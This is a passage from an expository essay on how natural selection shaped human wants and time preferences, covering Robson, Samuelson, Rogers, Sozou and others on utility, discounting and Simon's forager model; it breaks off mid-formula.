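The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since used human evolution as an analogy for training AI, restated the idea in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). His main example is the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago these were scarce and valuable, and people who enjoyed them were better nourished and left more children. A scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything those people could find, and eating too much can make a person ill and less likely to have children. A man whose doctor has just warned him about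 diabetes may still crave ice cream, which he would not do if he liked sugar only as a means to having descendants.

Acting on adaptations and maximising fitness lead to different behaviour when conditions change. A creature that pursued fitness itself would give up sweets when they became harmful and take up sperm donation when it became possible. Where conditions resemble those in which the adaptations spread, however, it is reasonable to say that organisms maximise fitness by acting on their adaptations, much as a chess program tries to win by carrying out instructions. Biologists often predict animal behaviour successfully by asking what would maximise fitness.

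The critic could reply that people still maximise fitness but are mistaken about what will increase it. However, the men in Symons's example know how sperm donation works. If we also count their lack of interest as a mistake, no behaviour could show that people don't maximise fitness, just as no behaviour could contradict a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a person does.

### What people inherit and what they learn

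Adaptations can be flexible, since learning and reasoning are adaptations. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, asks why selection would have produced creatures that want things and work out how to get them, rather than creatures with fixed responses.

His answer uses what economists call a principal-agent problem. The owner of a firm (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) who knows far more about the daily business. The owner can't usefully dictate every action, so she offers a contract that rewards the manager for profits and leaves the details to him. The economist Ken Binmore compared natural selection to the owner and the individual to the manager. The utility function is like the contract, because it determines what the individual finds rewarding.

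Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, explain that this contract has no designer and is shorthand for a simpler process. People inherit different utility functions, and the functions whose bearers leave the most offspring become more common. If enough variety arises, the function that spreads will be close to the one a designer would have chosen to maximise fitness.

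Robson and Robalino set out the argument with a forager who must decide which foods to look for, where to look, and how to divide her time. If she spends a share πᵢ of her time looking for food i, in a place where she can find it at a rate pᵢ, she gets πᵢpᵢ of it. She has offspring at a rate of

λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …),

where λ is the function that relates diet to offspring.

Suppose first that the best places to find each food stayed the same for thousands of generations. Foragers would not need to want anything, because selection could favour those who went straight to those places and spent the right amount of time there, much as a newly hatched turtle heads for the sea.

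Rivers dry up and herds move on too quickly for inherited behaviour to keep pace, but the forager can see these changes and learn the rates for herself. She can't easily learn λ, because she would have to compare many lives to find out whether people who eat both meat and fruit have more surviving children than people who eat only fruit. Selection has in effect already made this comparison, because people whose appetites led them to a better diet left more offspring.

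The forager does best by combining inherited and learned information. She inherits λ as her utility function, so each mixture of foods satisfies her in proportion to its past effect on reproduction. She then learns where the foods are and chooses the places and times that satisfy her most. She does as well as someone who knew both λ and the local rates from the start, although she may not know that food affects fertility.

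Robson and Samuelson apply the same reasoning to status. Depending on the setting, a person may have to hide food, get an education, befriend her neighbours or drive them away to gain status. An inherited list of instructions could not cover all these cases, but someone who enjoys being respected and can learn what earns respect locally doesn't need one. The same is true of sex, since the desire can be much the same everywhere while the ways of attracting a partner vary.

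Values are also a compact way to store preferences. A hundred foods form 4,950 pairs, so a creature that inherited a separate response to each pair would need 4,950 responses, while one that attached a value to each food would need only a hundred values and the ability to compare them.

For this to work, animals have to be good at learning local conditions. Robson describes a 1978 experiment in which John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor let great tits, a common European bird, choose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which source was better, and their total came within 5% of the highest average total any strategy could have achieved.

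Real appetites are much cruder than the model's λ, and few people crave exactly the nutrients they lack. An inherited appetite is also reliable only under conditions like those in which it evolved. Cheap sugar changed λ, and appetites have had little time to evolve in response.

### Why not simply want children?

So far the model explains why people have wants, but not why they want food and status as well as children. In evolutionary terms, food is only a means to reproduction. A creature that wanted only offspring could try different ways of living and repeat whichever produced the most.

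Robson and Robalino show the difficulty with two options. Option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, for an expected 5/3 offspring. Option B reverses these probabilities, for an expected 4/3. A creature that doesn't know these probabilities tries each option once, then commits to the one that gave more offspring, or picks at random if they tied.

| Result of the trial | Probability | Choice |
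|---|---|---|
| A gives two, B gives one | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | A |
| A gives one, B gives two | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | B |
| Both give the same number | 4/9 | A or B, with equal chances |

The experimenting creature picks B with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. One born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. Leaving out offspring from the trials, the experimenter can expect 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56, compared with 1.67 for the creature born preferring A. The difference is only about 7%, but it compounds, so after ten generations the family that inherited the preference would be about twice as large as an experimenting family that began at the same size.

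More trials would help, but each takes at least one birth. A creature that tried each option five times would need at least ten offspring and would still choose wrongly about 14% of the time. In a population of stable size, a couple has on average only two children who survive to have children of their own. By contrast, a forager can learn from several meals a day.

The inherited preference does better in this example because A is always better. If A were better for half of the population and B for the other half, depending on where they lived, a creature born preferring A would have 1.5 offspring on average, slightly fewer than the experimenter. By the same arithmetic, the inherited preference does better only if A is better for more than two thirds of individuals. We should therefore expect people to inherit a liking for things that helped almost everywhere, such as food and warmth, and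 to learn the things that vary from place to place.

Reasoning could replace trial and error, but the reasoning would be very hard. A person who wanted to maximise fitness would have to predict how every choice affected her reproduction, and decide how many fewer children to have so that the others could do better. Robson compares this problem to chess. The program Deep Blue could not calculate most games to the end, so it searched a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the position using values for the pieces and their placement. In Robson's account, such values could come from the records of many complete games. A program that assigns a knight the right value can make a move that helps it forty moves later without having calculated that far ahead.

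Human wants may work in a similar way. A child who plays with other children because it is fun may gain allies she needs twenty years later, even though she may be planning no further ahead than that afternoon.

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), Rayo and Robson point out that someone who wants food or status for its own sake will sometimes accept fewer offspring to get more of it. They also show that the strength of a want need not match what it adds to fitness, because that strength also depends on what people can find out for themselves. A mother who cares about her children can see that a fire keeps them warm, so she doesn't need an inborn love of fires. She can't see what salt does for them, so a strong taste for salt could be useful even if fire matters more for fitness.

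Most parents love their children intensely, and many people long to have a baby. But they usually want particular children to care for rather than as many descendants as possible. Couples who adopt can completely satisfy their desire for children to care for without having any descendants.

Yudkowsky gives a more historical explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Animals were learning from pleasure and pain long before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An early animal could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help it breed in spring, but it could learn which foods tasted good. When our ancestors began to reason, they used this ability to get things they already enjoyed. This required a much smaller change than rebuilding their motives around reproduction. Before the twentieth century, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness, which counts both a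 person's own reproduction and her effect on the reproduction of her relatives.

The two explanations are compatible, but they differ about whether many wants were the best possible arrangement. In Robson's model, inherited wants are the best solution for a creature that knows little about what affects reproduction. Yudkowsky thinks a better design was possible in principle. A person could be born with reproduction as her only goal and extensive knowledge of how to achieve it. She would eat because she knew that starving people have no children, and would stop eating sweets when they became harmful. On his account, people aren't like this because selection can only make small changes to existing brains.

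### Wants that mislead people about their future

A person who wants to maximise utility over her life has to predict how much she will enjoy the results of her choices. People often predict this badly. In 1998 the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman reported that students in Michigan expected people in California to be more satisfied with their lives, but that students in the two places were about equally satisfied.

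Psychologists describe this as a gap between two kinds of utility. Decision utility is the attraction that drives a choice, such as the appeal of California to someone thinking of moving there. Experienced utility is how good life feels after the choice. If decision utility is systematically higher than experienced utility, people seem to be making mistakes, and might do better by predicting their feelings more accurately.

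Robson and Samuelson argue that selection could have produced the gap without causing any mistakes that reduce fitness. They start from two limits on feelings. Feelings have a maximum strength, because they depend on physical processes in the brain, and people can't reliably tell apart two feelings that differ very slightly. Either limit would be harmless on its own. If feelings had a maximum strength but people could detect any difference between them, a very flat scale would still rank every option correctly. With both limits, a flat scale makes many options feel the same.

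Robson and Robalino argue that this is why a brain's scale of value has to shift with its circumstances. In their example, a creature must choose the better of two outcomes but can only tell whether each is above or below a threshold. It will make the fewest errors if the threshold is at the median of the outcomes it usually meets, but it will still choose wrongly a quarter of the time. With nine thresholds that divide the usual outcomes into ten equally likely groups, it will be wrong only 5% of the time. But if conditions improve so much that nearly every outcome is above the top threshold, it will have to guess almost every time until the thresholds move up.

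This explains why feelings adapt, but not why people fail to expect them to. To explain that failure, Robson and Samuelson consider two successive choices, such as whether to move to California and then how to spend one's time there. Before the first choice, a person's feelings should distinguish between good and bad places to live. After she has moved, that comparison is no longer useful, and her feelings should distinguish between good and bad ways to spend a day there. Her feelings therefore adapt to her new circumstances. If she had foreseen this, she might have expected to be about equally happy wherever she lived, and would have had little reason to choose carefully.

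They also give an example in which accurate foresight is harmful. Suppose a person can put an amount of effort x, between 0 and 1, into something that will help her later. In one version of their example, the effort costs her x² now and x² again later, because she is still worn out, but brings a later gain of 2x. All of these are measured in fitness, so her net gain is

2x − 2x².

The best choice is x = 1/2, for a net gain of 1/2. But someone who could predict her own feelings exactly would know that she would be used to the cost by the time the gain arrived. If she cared only about how she would feel then, she would ignore the cost and choose x = 1, for a net gain of zero, and an observer would think her extraordinarily patient.

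In the simplest form of the model, a person's feelings about each outcome are always either the best or the worst possible. Robson and Samuelson show that the gap remains when feelings can take many values in between. They have shown that selection could favour such a gap, but the California result has simpler explanations. Schkade and Kahneman thought that people asked about California concentrated on the weather and forgot that most of daily life would be the same.

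Robson and Samuelson's claim that people choose correctly also depends on fitness being the standard. They accept that nobody has a duty to maximise fitness, but see no particular reason to use experienced utility instead. Someone who moves to feel happier does have such a reason, and should take adaptation into account. Even if fitness is the standard, decision utility is reliable only for the kinds of things that affected our ancestors' reproduction, and it isn't obvious that sunny winters in Los Angeles are among them.

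If what attracts people differs from what makes them happy, maximising utility over a lifetime becomes ambiguous. A woman who always chose what attracted her most could have consistent preferences and still be less happy than she might have been. If she learnt to predict her feelings perfectly and chose what would make her happiest, she would be maximising something else.

### Will people evolve to want descendants directly?

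The economist Robin Hanson thinks that our many wants may be temporary. In *On Evolved Values* he predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that what they value is having more descendants. He accepts that people now have a jumble of habits and desires that they understand poorly. But people can also think abstractly, and he argues that a simple, abstract goal would help them more than the jumble does in varied and changing environments. When conditions change, a taste for sugar can become harmful, but a person who wants descendants will still be aiming at reproduction.

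Hanson expects this whether our descendants are biological or artificial, and under almost any kind of society. If a government decided who could have children, for example, selection would favour people who sought influence over it to have more. He leaves some details open, such as how such people would weigh near descendants against distant ones. The only way he sees to prevent this outcome is to stop or greatly slow selection. That would take a powerful government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks such a civilisation might slowly decay.

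Robson's model supports Hanson's prediction for creatures with good enough records. In the model, offspring are a poor thing to want because a creature learns only from its own few results, but a person who can read and count can also learn from other people's. Suppose she could look up how many offspring 100 people had after choosing option A, and how many another 100 had after choosing B. If she chose the option with the higher average, she would be wrong less than once in a million times. The inborn preference for A would then have almost no advantage, and if B became the better option, she could switch while people with the inborn preference kept choosing A.

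Such records are harder to get than this example implies. Children are easy to count, but selection also depends on later generations. To learn whether people with two well-educated children end up with more great-grandchildren than people with five, a researcher might have to wait most of a century, and by then schools, jobs and medicine would have changed. A person who wanted descendants would have to rely on signs that appear sooner, such as her children's health and income. She would then pursue many of the same things as everyone else, but would drop any that she found no longer helped.

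Selection would also have to start from the people who exist now. Yudkowsky allows that people might become pure fitness-maximisers after perhaps another billion years of natural selection, but selection could much sooner strengthen a want they already have. Contraception has weakened the link between wanting sex and having children, so the desire for children now matters more. If people inherit differences in how much they enjoy caring for babies, those who enjoy it most will probably have more children, and the desire will spread.

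Culture can have the same effect. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, double their numbers about every twenty years, largely because they have big families and most of their children stay in the community. They value faith and family life, and neither requires them to value descendants in the abstract. Hanson could reply that they depend on conditions that may not last, such as affordable farmland and a government that tolerates their way of life. If those conditions changed, people who cared only about descendants could abandon the farms and the faith for whatever worked better. But they would gain an advantage only if they recognised the change in time. Until then, a couple who had eight children because they loved babies would do just as well as a couple who had eight because they had calculated that it was best.

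## How strongly should an evolved creature discount the future?

A person who likes food and loves babies must still decide how much to give up now to have more later. Hunter-gatherer mothers often faced this choice. In *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, Chu, Chien and Lee (2008) describe a woman who could have another baby soon or build up her strength first. A short gap between births would harm both her and the child she already had. If people inherited different degrees of patience, those who made such choices well would have left more descendants, and their degree of patience would have spread.

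The simplest calculation gives a discount rate of only a few per cent a year. Many experiments find much higher rates, so economists and biologists have looked for other reasons why selection might have made people impatient.

### Mortality plus population growth

The obvious reason for a creature to discount the future is that it might die first. A creature with a 20% chance of dying before next year should value a birth next year at no more than 80% of a birth now. Other animals seem to fit this pattern. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, note that predators typically kill fewer birds than ground-living mammals of similar size, and that birds put more into maintaining their bodies and live longer.

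Population growth is a less obvious reason. Robson and colleagues show how it enters with a creature that breeds at age one and, if it is still alive, again at age two, and then dies. Suppose it has a offspring at age one and b at age two, survives from one to two with probability p, and all its offspring reach age one. If nₜ is the number of one-year-olds in year t, then

nₜ₊₁ = a nₜ + p b nₜ₋₁.

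The last term counts the offspring of two-year-olds, who are the survivors of last year's one-year-olds. In time the population grows by the same factor, λ, every year. Then nₜ₊₁ equals λnₜ and nₜ₋₁ equals nₜ/λ, and dividing by nₜ gives

λ = a + (p/λ) b.

The type with the largest λ eventually outnumbers the others. In this sum, a birth at age two counts only p/λ as much as a birth at age one.

Suppose a is 1, b is 2.5 and p is 0.8. Then λ is 2, because 1 + (0.8/2) × 2.5 = 2. The population doubles every year, and a birth at age two counts for 0.8/2, or 40%, of a birth at age one. Suppose some individuals inherit a little more patience, and have 0.1 fewer offspring at age one but 0.2 more at age two if they survive to it. They average 3.06 offspring over their lives instead of 3, but their numbers grow by a factor of only 1.987 a year. If the two types began in equal numbers, the patient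 type would be about half as numerous as the other after a century.

The patient type loses because an offspring born this year can itself reproduce while the patient parent is still waiting. The population will have doubled by next year, so an offspring born then will make up half as large a share of it as one born this year.

For creatures with longer lives, biologists use the Euler–Lotka equation,

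1 = Σ lₓ mₓ / λˣ,

where lₓ is the chance of surviving to age x and mₓ is the number of offspring a survivor expects to have at that age. The sum has the same form as Samuelson's discounted utility, with births in place of utility. When the rates are small, the yearly discount rate is roughly the mortality rate plus the population growth rate. Robson and Robalino see this as a biological basis for two assumptions that otherwise look arbitrary: that benefits at different dates simply add up, and that the discount rate is constant apart from changes in mortality.

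Mortality changes with age, but this doesn't make people's preferences inconsistent over time. A girl of ten who compares a benefit at 59 with one at 60 should discount the later one by the risk of dying at 59. At 59 she will face the same risk and should use the same discount, so she has no reason to change her mind.

The formula assumes that risks are idiosyncratic, meaning that they strike individuals separately, as snakebites do. Droughts and epidemics, which strike everyone together, need a different calculation.

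### What the formula implies for people

For most of human history, population growth must have been close to zero. At even 0.1% a year, a population of 1,000 would have passed eight billion in about 16,000 years, and our ancestors had almost two million years. The evolved discount rate should therefore depend mainly on mortality. Robson and colleagues cite Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan's studies of hunter-gatherers, which estimate the yearly risk of dying at about 1% at age ten and 4% at sixty.

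At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 30 years away keeps 74% of its weight, and at 4% it keeps 31%. If the risk rose evenly from 1% to 4% between the ages of ten and sixty, a ten-year-old should give a benefit at sixty a little over a quarter of the weight of the same benefit now. On these figures an evolved creature would be quite patient, with a discount rate close to the 4% or so that economists often assume when they model retirement saving.

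Robson and Robalino argue that selection could have shaped patience in hunter-gatherers, who stored almost nothing, because they moved resources across their lives by sharing them between generations. In the groups with available data, children eat far more than they produce, and adults produce far more than they eat. The young in effect borrow food and return it by feeding the next generation. This gives them years to learn to hunt and gather, which is worthwhile only if people live long enough to use what they learn. Robson and Robalino calculate that with human food production and consumption but chimpanzee death rates, too few adults would survive to feed the young, and the population would collapse.

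This shows that hunter-gatherers made large investments over time, but not that each person chose how much to invest. A hunter whose camp expected him to share his meat had little say in how much of it went to children. Robson and Robalino suggest that individuals could still have made small choices, since they owned things such as bows, which they could make well or badly.

### Saving for a daughter

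*Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994) proposed that impatience also arises because children share only half of a parent's genes. Suppose a 29-year-old mother can give something up now to benefit her newborn daughter in 29 years, when the daughter will be as old as her mother is today. Rogers compared the two women using reproductive value, which is the number of future offspring expected at a given age, discounted by population growth. Both women have the same reproductive value at 29, so a small improvement in the chance of surviving is worth the same to each.

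But a rare gene that leads the mother to save has only a one in two chance of being in her daughter. The gene will spread only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother gives up. If T is the length of a generation and r is the discount rate, the break-even point is

eʳᵀ = 2, so r = (ln 2)/T.

Rogers used a generation length of 28.9 years, based on records of Taiwan in 1906, which gives a discount rate of ln(2)/28.9, or 2.4% a year. He said that in a market economy people would lend and borrow until the long-term real interest rate matched this discount rate. Actual real rates were near 2%, which he counted in favour of the theory.

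Benefits don't always go to a daughter at exactly the right age, so Rogers also used birth records from nineteenth-century Utah to calculate discount rates when each benefit goes to whichever family member can make the most of it, including the woman herself. A woman of 20 should discount at 5.9% a year for the first five years, because her own reproductive value is falling, and at under 1% between the ages of 35 and 40. A benefit at 40 should be worth about 53% as much to her as the same benefit at 20. For delays of more than 50 years, the rate settles near 2% at every age.

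Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, found that the argument doesn't hold up. One problem is that Rogers's measure of reproductive value treats all newborns as identical. If mothers save for their children and have more to spare at some ages than at others, some children will inherit more than their siblings, survive better and leave more descendants. In Robson and Szentes's example, creatures can live to the age of three but have resources only at two. Two-year-olds save for their newborns, while the offspring of one- and three-year-olds get nothing. Parents who followed Rogers's measure would save too little, and the descendants of parents who saved more would come to outnumber theirs.

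The second problem is more damaging to the 2% figure. A woman of 20 who saves for her newborn daughter to use the money at 20 breaks even only if her savings double in 20 years, which takes 3.5% a year. A woman of 30 who saves for her newborn daughter to use the money at 30 needs only 2.3%. Both can't break even exactly at the same interest rate, so Rogers's condition can't describe all such gifts, and it may not describe any.

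In the example, parents can also save for a one-year-old to use at two, which is the kind of gift Rogers had in mind. But at two the offspring will have as much as the parent has now. An extra unit would do the offspring no more good than it does the parent, and the offspring carries the gene for giving it only half the time. The parent therefore does best to give nothing unless savings at least double. Gifts to newborns are different, because a newborn without a gift has nothing. These gifts determine how much the creatures save, and the return on savings can be far from ln 2 per generation.

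Robson and Szentes also point out that Rogers ignored the chance that the daughter would die before she received anything. They accept that sharing only half one's genes with a child affects how worthwhile it is to save, but this doesn't imply any particular discount rate and may not even make people less patient. In their later work with Iantchev, parents favour their own survival over their children's because each child carries only half their genes. Adults who look after themselves better are more likely to be alive next year, so they have less reason to discount the future. Sexual reproduction therefore makes people more patient under conditions that Robson and colleagues consider plausible.

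### Benefits that a whole group shares

Even where Rogers's halving applies, it depends on who receives the benefit. Suppose each couple has two children who survive to have children. A rare gene in a woman has a 1/2 chance of being in any one child, 1/4 in any one grandchild and 1/8 in any one great-grandchild. If she saves a necklace for a single great-grandchild, it has to do that child eight times as much good as it would do her for selection to favour saving it.

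But she will have two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so each generation contains one copy of the gene on average. If she digs a well that all of them can use without getting in each other's way, it helps as many copies of the gene in the third generation as in the first. The halving of relatedness therefore gives her no reason to discount the well's benefits to later generations.

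Robson and Szentes (2014), in *A biological theory of social discounting*, draw a related contrast in a model of economic growth. Parents pass on private wealth, which they save individually, and public wealth, which the group decides on together. Private saving evolves because some individuals leave more descendants than others, and public saving because some groups outgrow others. In the model, private wealth has to earn at least 2 to 3 percentage points a year more than public wealth, so people are much more patient when they choose together. The gap is about as large as the 2.4% Rogers calculated.

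This may help explain why the same person could borrow at a high interest rate and vote for a reservoir that will take twenty years to build. However, the model relies on selection between groups, and many biologists doubt that this has been strong enough to shape human preferences. People marry into other groups, and newcomers can use the well too, so it is harder for a patient group to keep its advantage.

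*Individual and social discounting in a viscous population* models individuals who live in separate patches and sometimes move between them. In this model too, the discount rate is generally lower for benefits to the community than for benefits to the individual. The difference is largest when few individuals move and when disasters destroy whole patches much less often than individuals die. For example, a woman whose family has lived in one valley for generations can expect a well to serve her relatives long after her death. If her relatives are likely to move away, or a flood is likely to bury the well, she has less reason to dig it.

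The model also covers decisions that a community enforces on all its members. Members then invest more, for example by digging more wells, because nobody can leave the work to others, but their discount rate stays the same.

An account of how selection shaped human impatience doesn't settle which discount rate a government ought to use. Robson and Robalino compare two well-known economic studies of global warming. William Nordhaus used a moderate rate, which makes the problem look more manageable, while Nicholas Stern used a rate near zero and reached much more alarming conclusions. Stern's reason was ethical, so he could accept the evolutionary account in full and still hold that a government shouldn't share that impatience.

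### Why shared disasters raise the rate

The calculation so far assumes that each creature lives or dies independently of the others. It changes if some risks, such as droughts, epidemics and hard winters, strike everyone together. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) shows that people facing these aggregate risks can evolve to be more impatient than their average risk of death would suggest.

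Take two populations in which individuals have the same 75% chance of surviving an average year:

| Type of risk | Survive a good year | Survive a bad year | Left after one good and one bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiosyncratic | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| Aggregate | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If good and bad years are equally common, the population with aggregate risk shrinks faster, although its members face no higher average risk. Survival rates multiply from year to year, so long-run growth depends on their geometric mean, about 71% here, rather than their ordinary average of 75%.

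Now suppose that births multiply each population by 1.41 a year before anyone dies. With aggregate risk, the population then has zero long-run growth. Its average mortality is 25%, so by the simple formula a birth next year should be worth 75% as much as one this year. The correct figure is 1/1.41, or 71%.

Suppose a creature can breed just before a hard winter or just after it. If the winter kills the same share of every age group, a parent who waits is as likely to die as the offspring of one who doesn't, so the winter doesn't affect which choice is better. By waiting, the parent loses only the births that an early offspring and its descendants could have produced in the meantime. That loss depends on how fast the population would grow if nobody died, which is 41% a year in both populations. With idiosyncratic risk, this rate equals actual growth plus mortality. Aggregate risk lowers actual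 growth but doesn't change the loss from waiting, so the discount rate is higher than actual growth plus average mortality.

Robson and Robalino apply this to the Ache of Paraguay, who lived by hunting and gathering until the twentieth century. They assume that a woman has a 15% chance of giving birth to a daughter in each year from 15 to 45. If nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5% a year, so selection would favour discounting the future at that rate. The population can't have grown that fast for long, so deaths must have cancelled the growth. If ordinary mortality was 2% a year, the rest of the deaths could have come from catastrophes that killed half the population about once every twenty years, or 97% about once every hundred.

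The rarer catastrophe adds only about one percentage point to a person's average yearly risk of death, but it raises the favoured discount rate by about 3.5 points compared with ordinary mortality alone.

Losing 97% of the population every century is hard to believe, though, and Robson and Robalino admit that it sounds suspiciously severe. In its defence, they cite a 2023 genetic study that concluded that about 99% of our ancestors died out a little less than a million years ago. Other geneticists have disputed this. The calculation also requires a crash like this every few generations, so even if this one happened, a single crash in a million years would have almost no effect on the average.

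Smaller crashes are more plausible. Gurven and Kaplan noted that present-day hunter-gatherer populations often grow by more than 2% a year, which our ancestors can't have kept up for long. They suggested that populations might have grown steadily for long periods and then collapsed. If this is right, and the collapses affected all ages equally, we could add growth of 2% to mortality of about 2% and get a discount rate of 4% or a little more.

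The result also changes if disasters affect some ages more than others. Robson and Samuelson find that if survival at each age varies somewhat independently, the favoured discount rate can fall as a person gets older. This looks like present bias, because a young person would discount the next few years more steeply than later ones. But the rate depends on her age, not on how far away the benefit is, so she would not reverse her plans.

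### Uncertain hazards

In 1998 the biologist Peter Sozou explained how a sensible creature might, at any age, discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. A reward may disappear before the creature can collect it, for example because a rival takes the food or a predator moves in beside it. A known, constant yearly risk leads to a constant discount rate, but if the creature doesn't know how large the risk is, the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

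Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that she lives in a safe place, where a stored reward has a 1% chance of disappearing each year, or a dangerous one, where the chance is 30%. The probability that the reward will remain after one year is the average of 99% and 70%, or 84.5%, so she should discount the first year by 15.5%. After ten years the probability is about 47%, nearly all of it from the case where the place is safe. After twenty years it is about 41%. She should therefore discount at little more than 1% a year between the tenth year and the twentieth.

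Sozou considered a whole range of possible risks. If small risks are more likely than large ones, following an exponential distribution with an average of k, the probability that a reward lasts until time t is

1/(1 + kt).

This is hyperbolic discounting, the formula Godoy's team fitted to the Tsimane' choices between money now and money later. The average k was 0.143 a day, so on Sozou's account people were acting as if a promised reward had about a one in eight chance of disappearing on the first day. That risk might be reasonable for meat in a camp where neighbours can ask for it. It seems too high for a payment from researchers who came back every three months, although people who had just met them couldn't have known they would return.

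Chu and colleagues also credit Sozou with explaining preference reversals, but uncertainty about the risk doesn't produce them by itself. The woman learns from waiting, just as someone who doubts a payer's honesty does. If her reward is still there after ten years, her place is almost certainly safe. She would reverse her plan only if she ignored this and stayed as uncertain about the risk as she was at the start.

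Robson and Samuelson have other reservations about this approach. It assumes that selection favours whoever consumes the most in total, regardless of when, whereas the Euler–Lotka equation implies discounting even without risk. It also assumes that the risks of ancestral life are built into people's tastes. A simpler possibility is that people judge the risk of each offer separately, and so discount a stranger's promise more than a bank's.

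### Does life expectancy predict patience?

If mortality shaped patience, people who expect short lives should be less willing to wait. Anthony Lee, Lisa DeBruine and Benedict Jones tested this in 2018 with 13,429 people in 54 countries. In countries with lower life expectancy, people were more likely to choose a smaller reward immediately over a larger one later.

Life expectancy has changed too much in the past century for genes to have kept pace, so the theory can explain the result only if people adjust their patience to the conditions they see around them. Robson and Robalino show that selection can favour such flexibility if conditions change from time to time and people can tell when they have. Many animals adjust the timing of their breeding to conditions. When warmer weather gave North American red squirrels more spruce cones to eat, females gave birth 18 days earlier on average.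 People may do something similar. Robson and Samuelson mention a study of Chicago by Margo Wilson and Martin Daly, in which women in neighbourhoods with higher mortality tended to have children younger.

The theory does not clearly predict that higher mortality makes people more impatient. In the Euler–Lotka equation, if mortality falls equally at all ages and fertility stays the same, population growth rises by the same amount. The sum of mortality and growth is unchanged, and so is the favoured discount rate. Higher mortality goes with greater impatience only if higher fertility balances it and keeps the population stable. Even then, Rogers calculated almost the same discount rates for a population with a life expectancy of 20 as for one with a life expectancy of 80. A defender of the mortality explanation would therefore have to say which version of the theory the data from the 54 countries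 support.

A bigger difficulty is that death rates are too low to explain how steeply people discount. Suppose a man has a 2% chance of dying in the next year, and someone offers him $100 today or more in a month. His chance of dying within the month is about 0.17%, so mortality alone would justify asking for only $100.17. If he refuses $110, he is discounting as if he had a 9% chance of dying in the next month, or a 68% chance of dying within the year. The average Tsimane' participant valued money a week away at half its value today. Mortality would justify this only if people had a 50% chance of dying within the week, a death rate no human population could survive.

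The 54-country study also found that differences in life expectancy mattered more when the delay was short, even though a higher death rate should matter more over longer delays. This may be partly because few people in any country were willing to wait for the most distant rewards, which would leave less room for countries to differ.

Poverty could explain the results even if people don't adjust their discounting to mortality. A fisherman with a broken net loses a day's catch for every day he waits for money to mend it. He may care as much about next month as anyone, but he will still do better by taking a smaller sum now. Countries with short life expectancy also tend to be poorer and have less reliable institutions, so people there have more reason to doubt a promise of later payment. A study that compares countries can adjust for average income, but it can't easily measure how much each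 respondent would lose by waiting.

Another way to test the models is to look at how patience changes with age, since they predict different patterns. Rogers predicted that young adults would be the most impatient. Chu and colleagues predict that discount rates are high in childhood, lowest in middle age and high again in old age. A young child gains a lot from food now because a bigger body can get more food later, while old people face rising mortality and falling fertility. Robson and colleagues expect older adults to be more patient than their death rates would justify. As people age, they produce less food and have less to pass on, so each extra bit becomes more valuable to their children. Lee, DeBruine and Jones found that older people, except the very old, were more willing to wait for some rewards. This fits Chu and colleagues' prediction best, although middle-aged people also tend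 to have more savings, which makes waiting easier.

### Do these rates leave room for long-range goals?

Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of people's discount rates as high as 12% to 20% a year, several times what individual mortality can justify. Robson and Robalino think that about 5% covers most estimates from outside the laboratory. They suspect that many of the higher rates found in experiments arise because the questions are difficult, as Oprea argued for choices between gambles.

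The gap is also much wider for short delays than for long ones. In Thaler's survey, the implied discount rate was very high for the first month but under 8% a year between the first year and the tenth. The evolutionary models mostly concern years and generations, and over those periods their rates are reasonably close to the ones implied by people's answers. They explain very little about why someone would refuse to wait a month for an extra ten dollars.

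For a long-range goal, the useful question is how much better a distant benefit has to be than one available now:

| Basis for the rate | Yearly rate | Times larger after 10 years | Times larger after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death at age 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Rogers's mother and daughter | 2.4% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Risk of death at age 60 | 4% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Ache births with shared catastrophes | 5.5% | 1.7 | 5.0 |
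| Estimates cited by Robson and Samuelson | 12% | 3.1 | 30 |
| | 20% | 6.2 | 237 |

A discount rate near 2% a year is compatible with long-range goals. A woman who discounted at that rate would start training for a career that took ten years to pay off if it promised about a fifth more than she gave up. Even at 20%, she might work for ten years towards something that mattered enough to her, such as a home of her own or a child's education, but only an exceptionally large reward would persuade her to work for thirty.

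A low discount rate doesn't give a creature long-range goals either. Wandering albatrosses usually don't breed until they are about ten years old, and many live for decades. Selection has made them give up early births for later ones, as a patient creature would. An albatross can do this simply because its body matures slowly, without any idea of what it will be doing in ten years. A person with the same discount rate can imagine her life in thirty years and work towards it, but whether she gains by doing so also depends on how much effort the planning takes and how often her forecasts are wrong.

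## When do short-sighted rules do better than long-range planning?

Even a perfectly patient creature may gain little from looking far ahead. Finding out what its options are and predicting where each one leads takes time and energy it could use to get food. If its predictions are usually wrong, it may do better to follow a simple rule and respond to whatever is in front of it. This argument doesn't depend on mortality or kinship as reasons to discount the future, so it applies even if the evolved discount rate is low.

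### Simon's forager

In 1956 the American social scientist Herbert Simon asked how little an organism needs to know to stay alive. He imagined a creature on a surface with a few heaps of food scattered at random. When it is hungry, it wanders until it sees a heap, then goes straight there and eats. It makes no plans and never compares one heap with another.

Its chance of starving depends on four numbers. A share p of all points have food, and d paths lead on from each point. The creature can see v moves ahead, and it can make H moves after a meal before it starves. Each move brings about dᵛ new points into view, and the chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) to the power dᵛ. To reach food in time, it has to see some at least v moves before its energy runs out, so it has H − v moves in which to look. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

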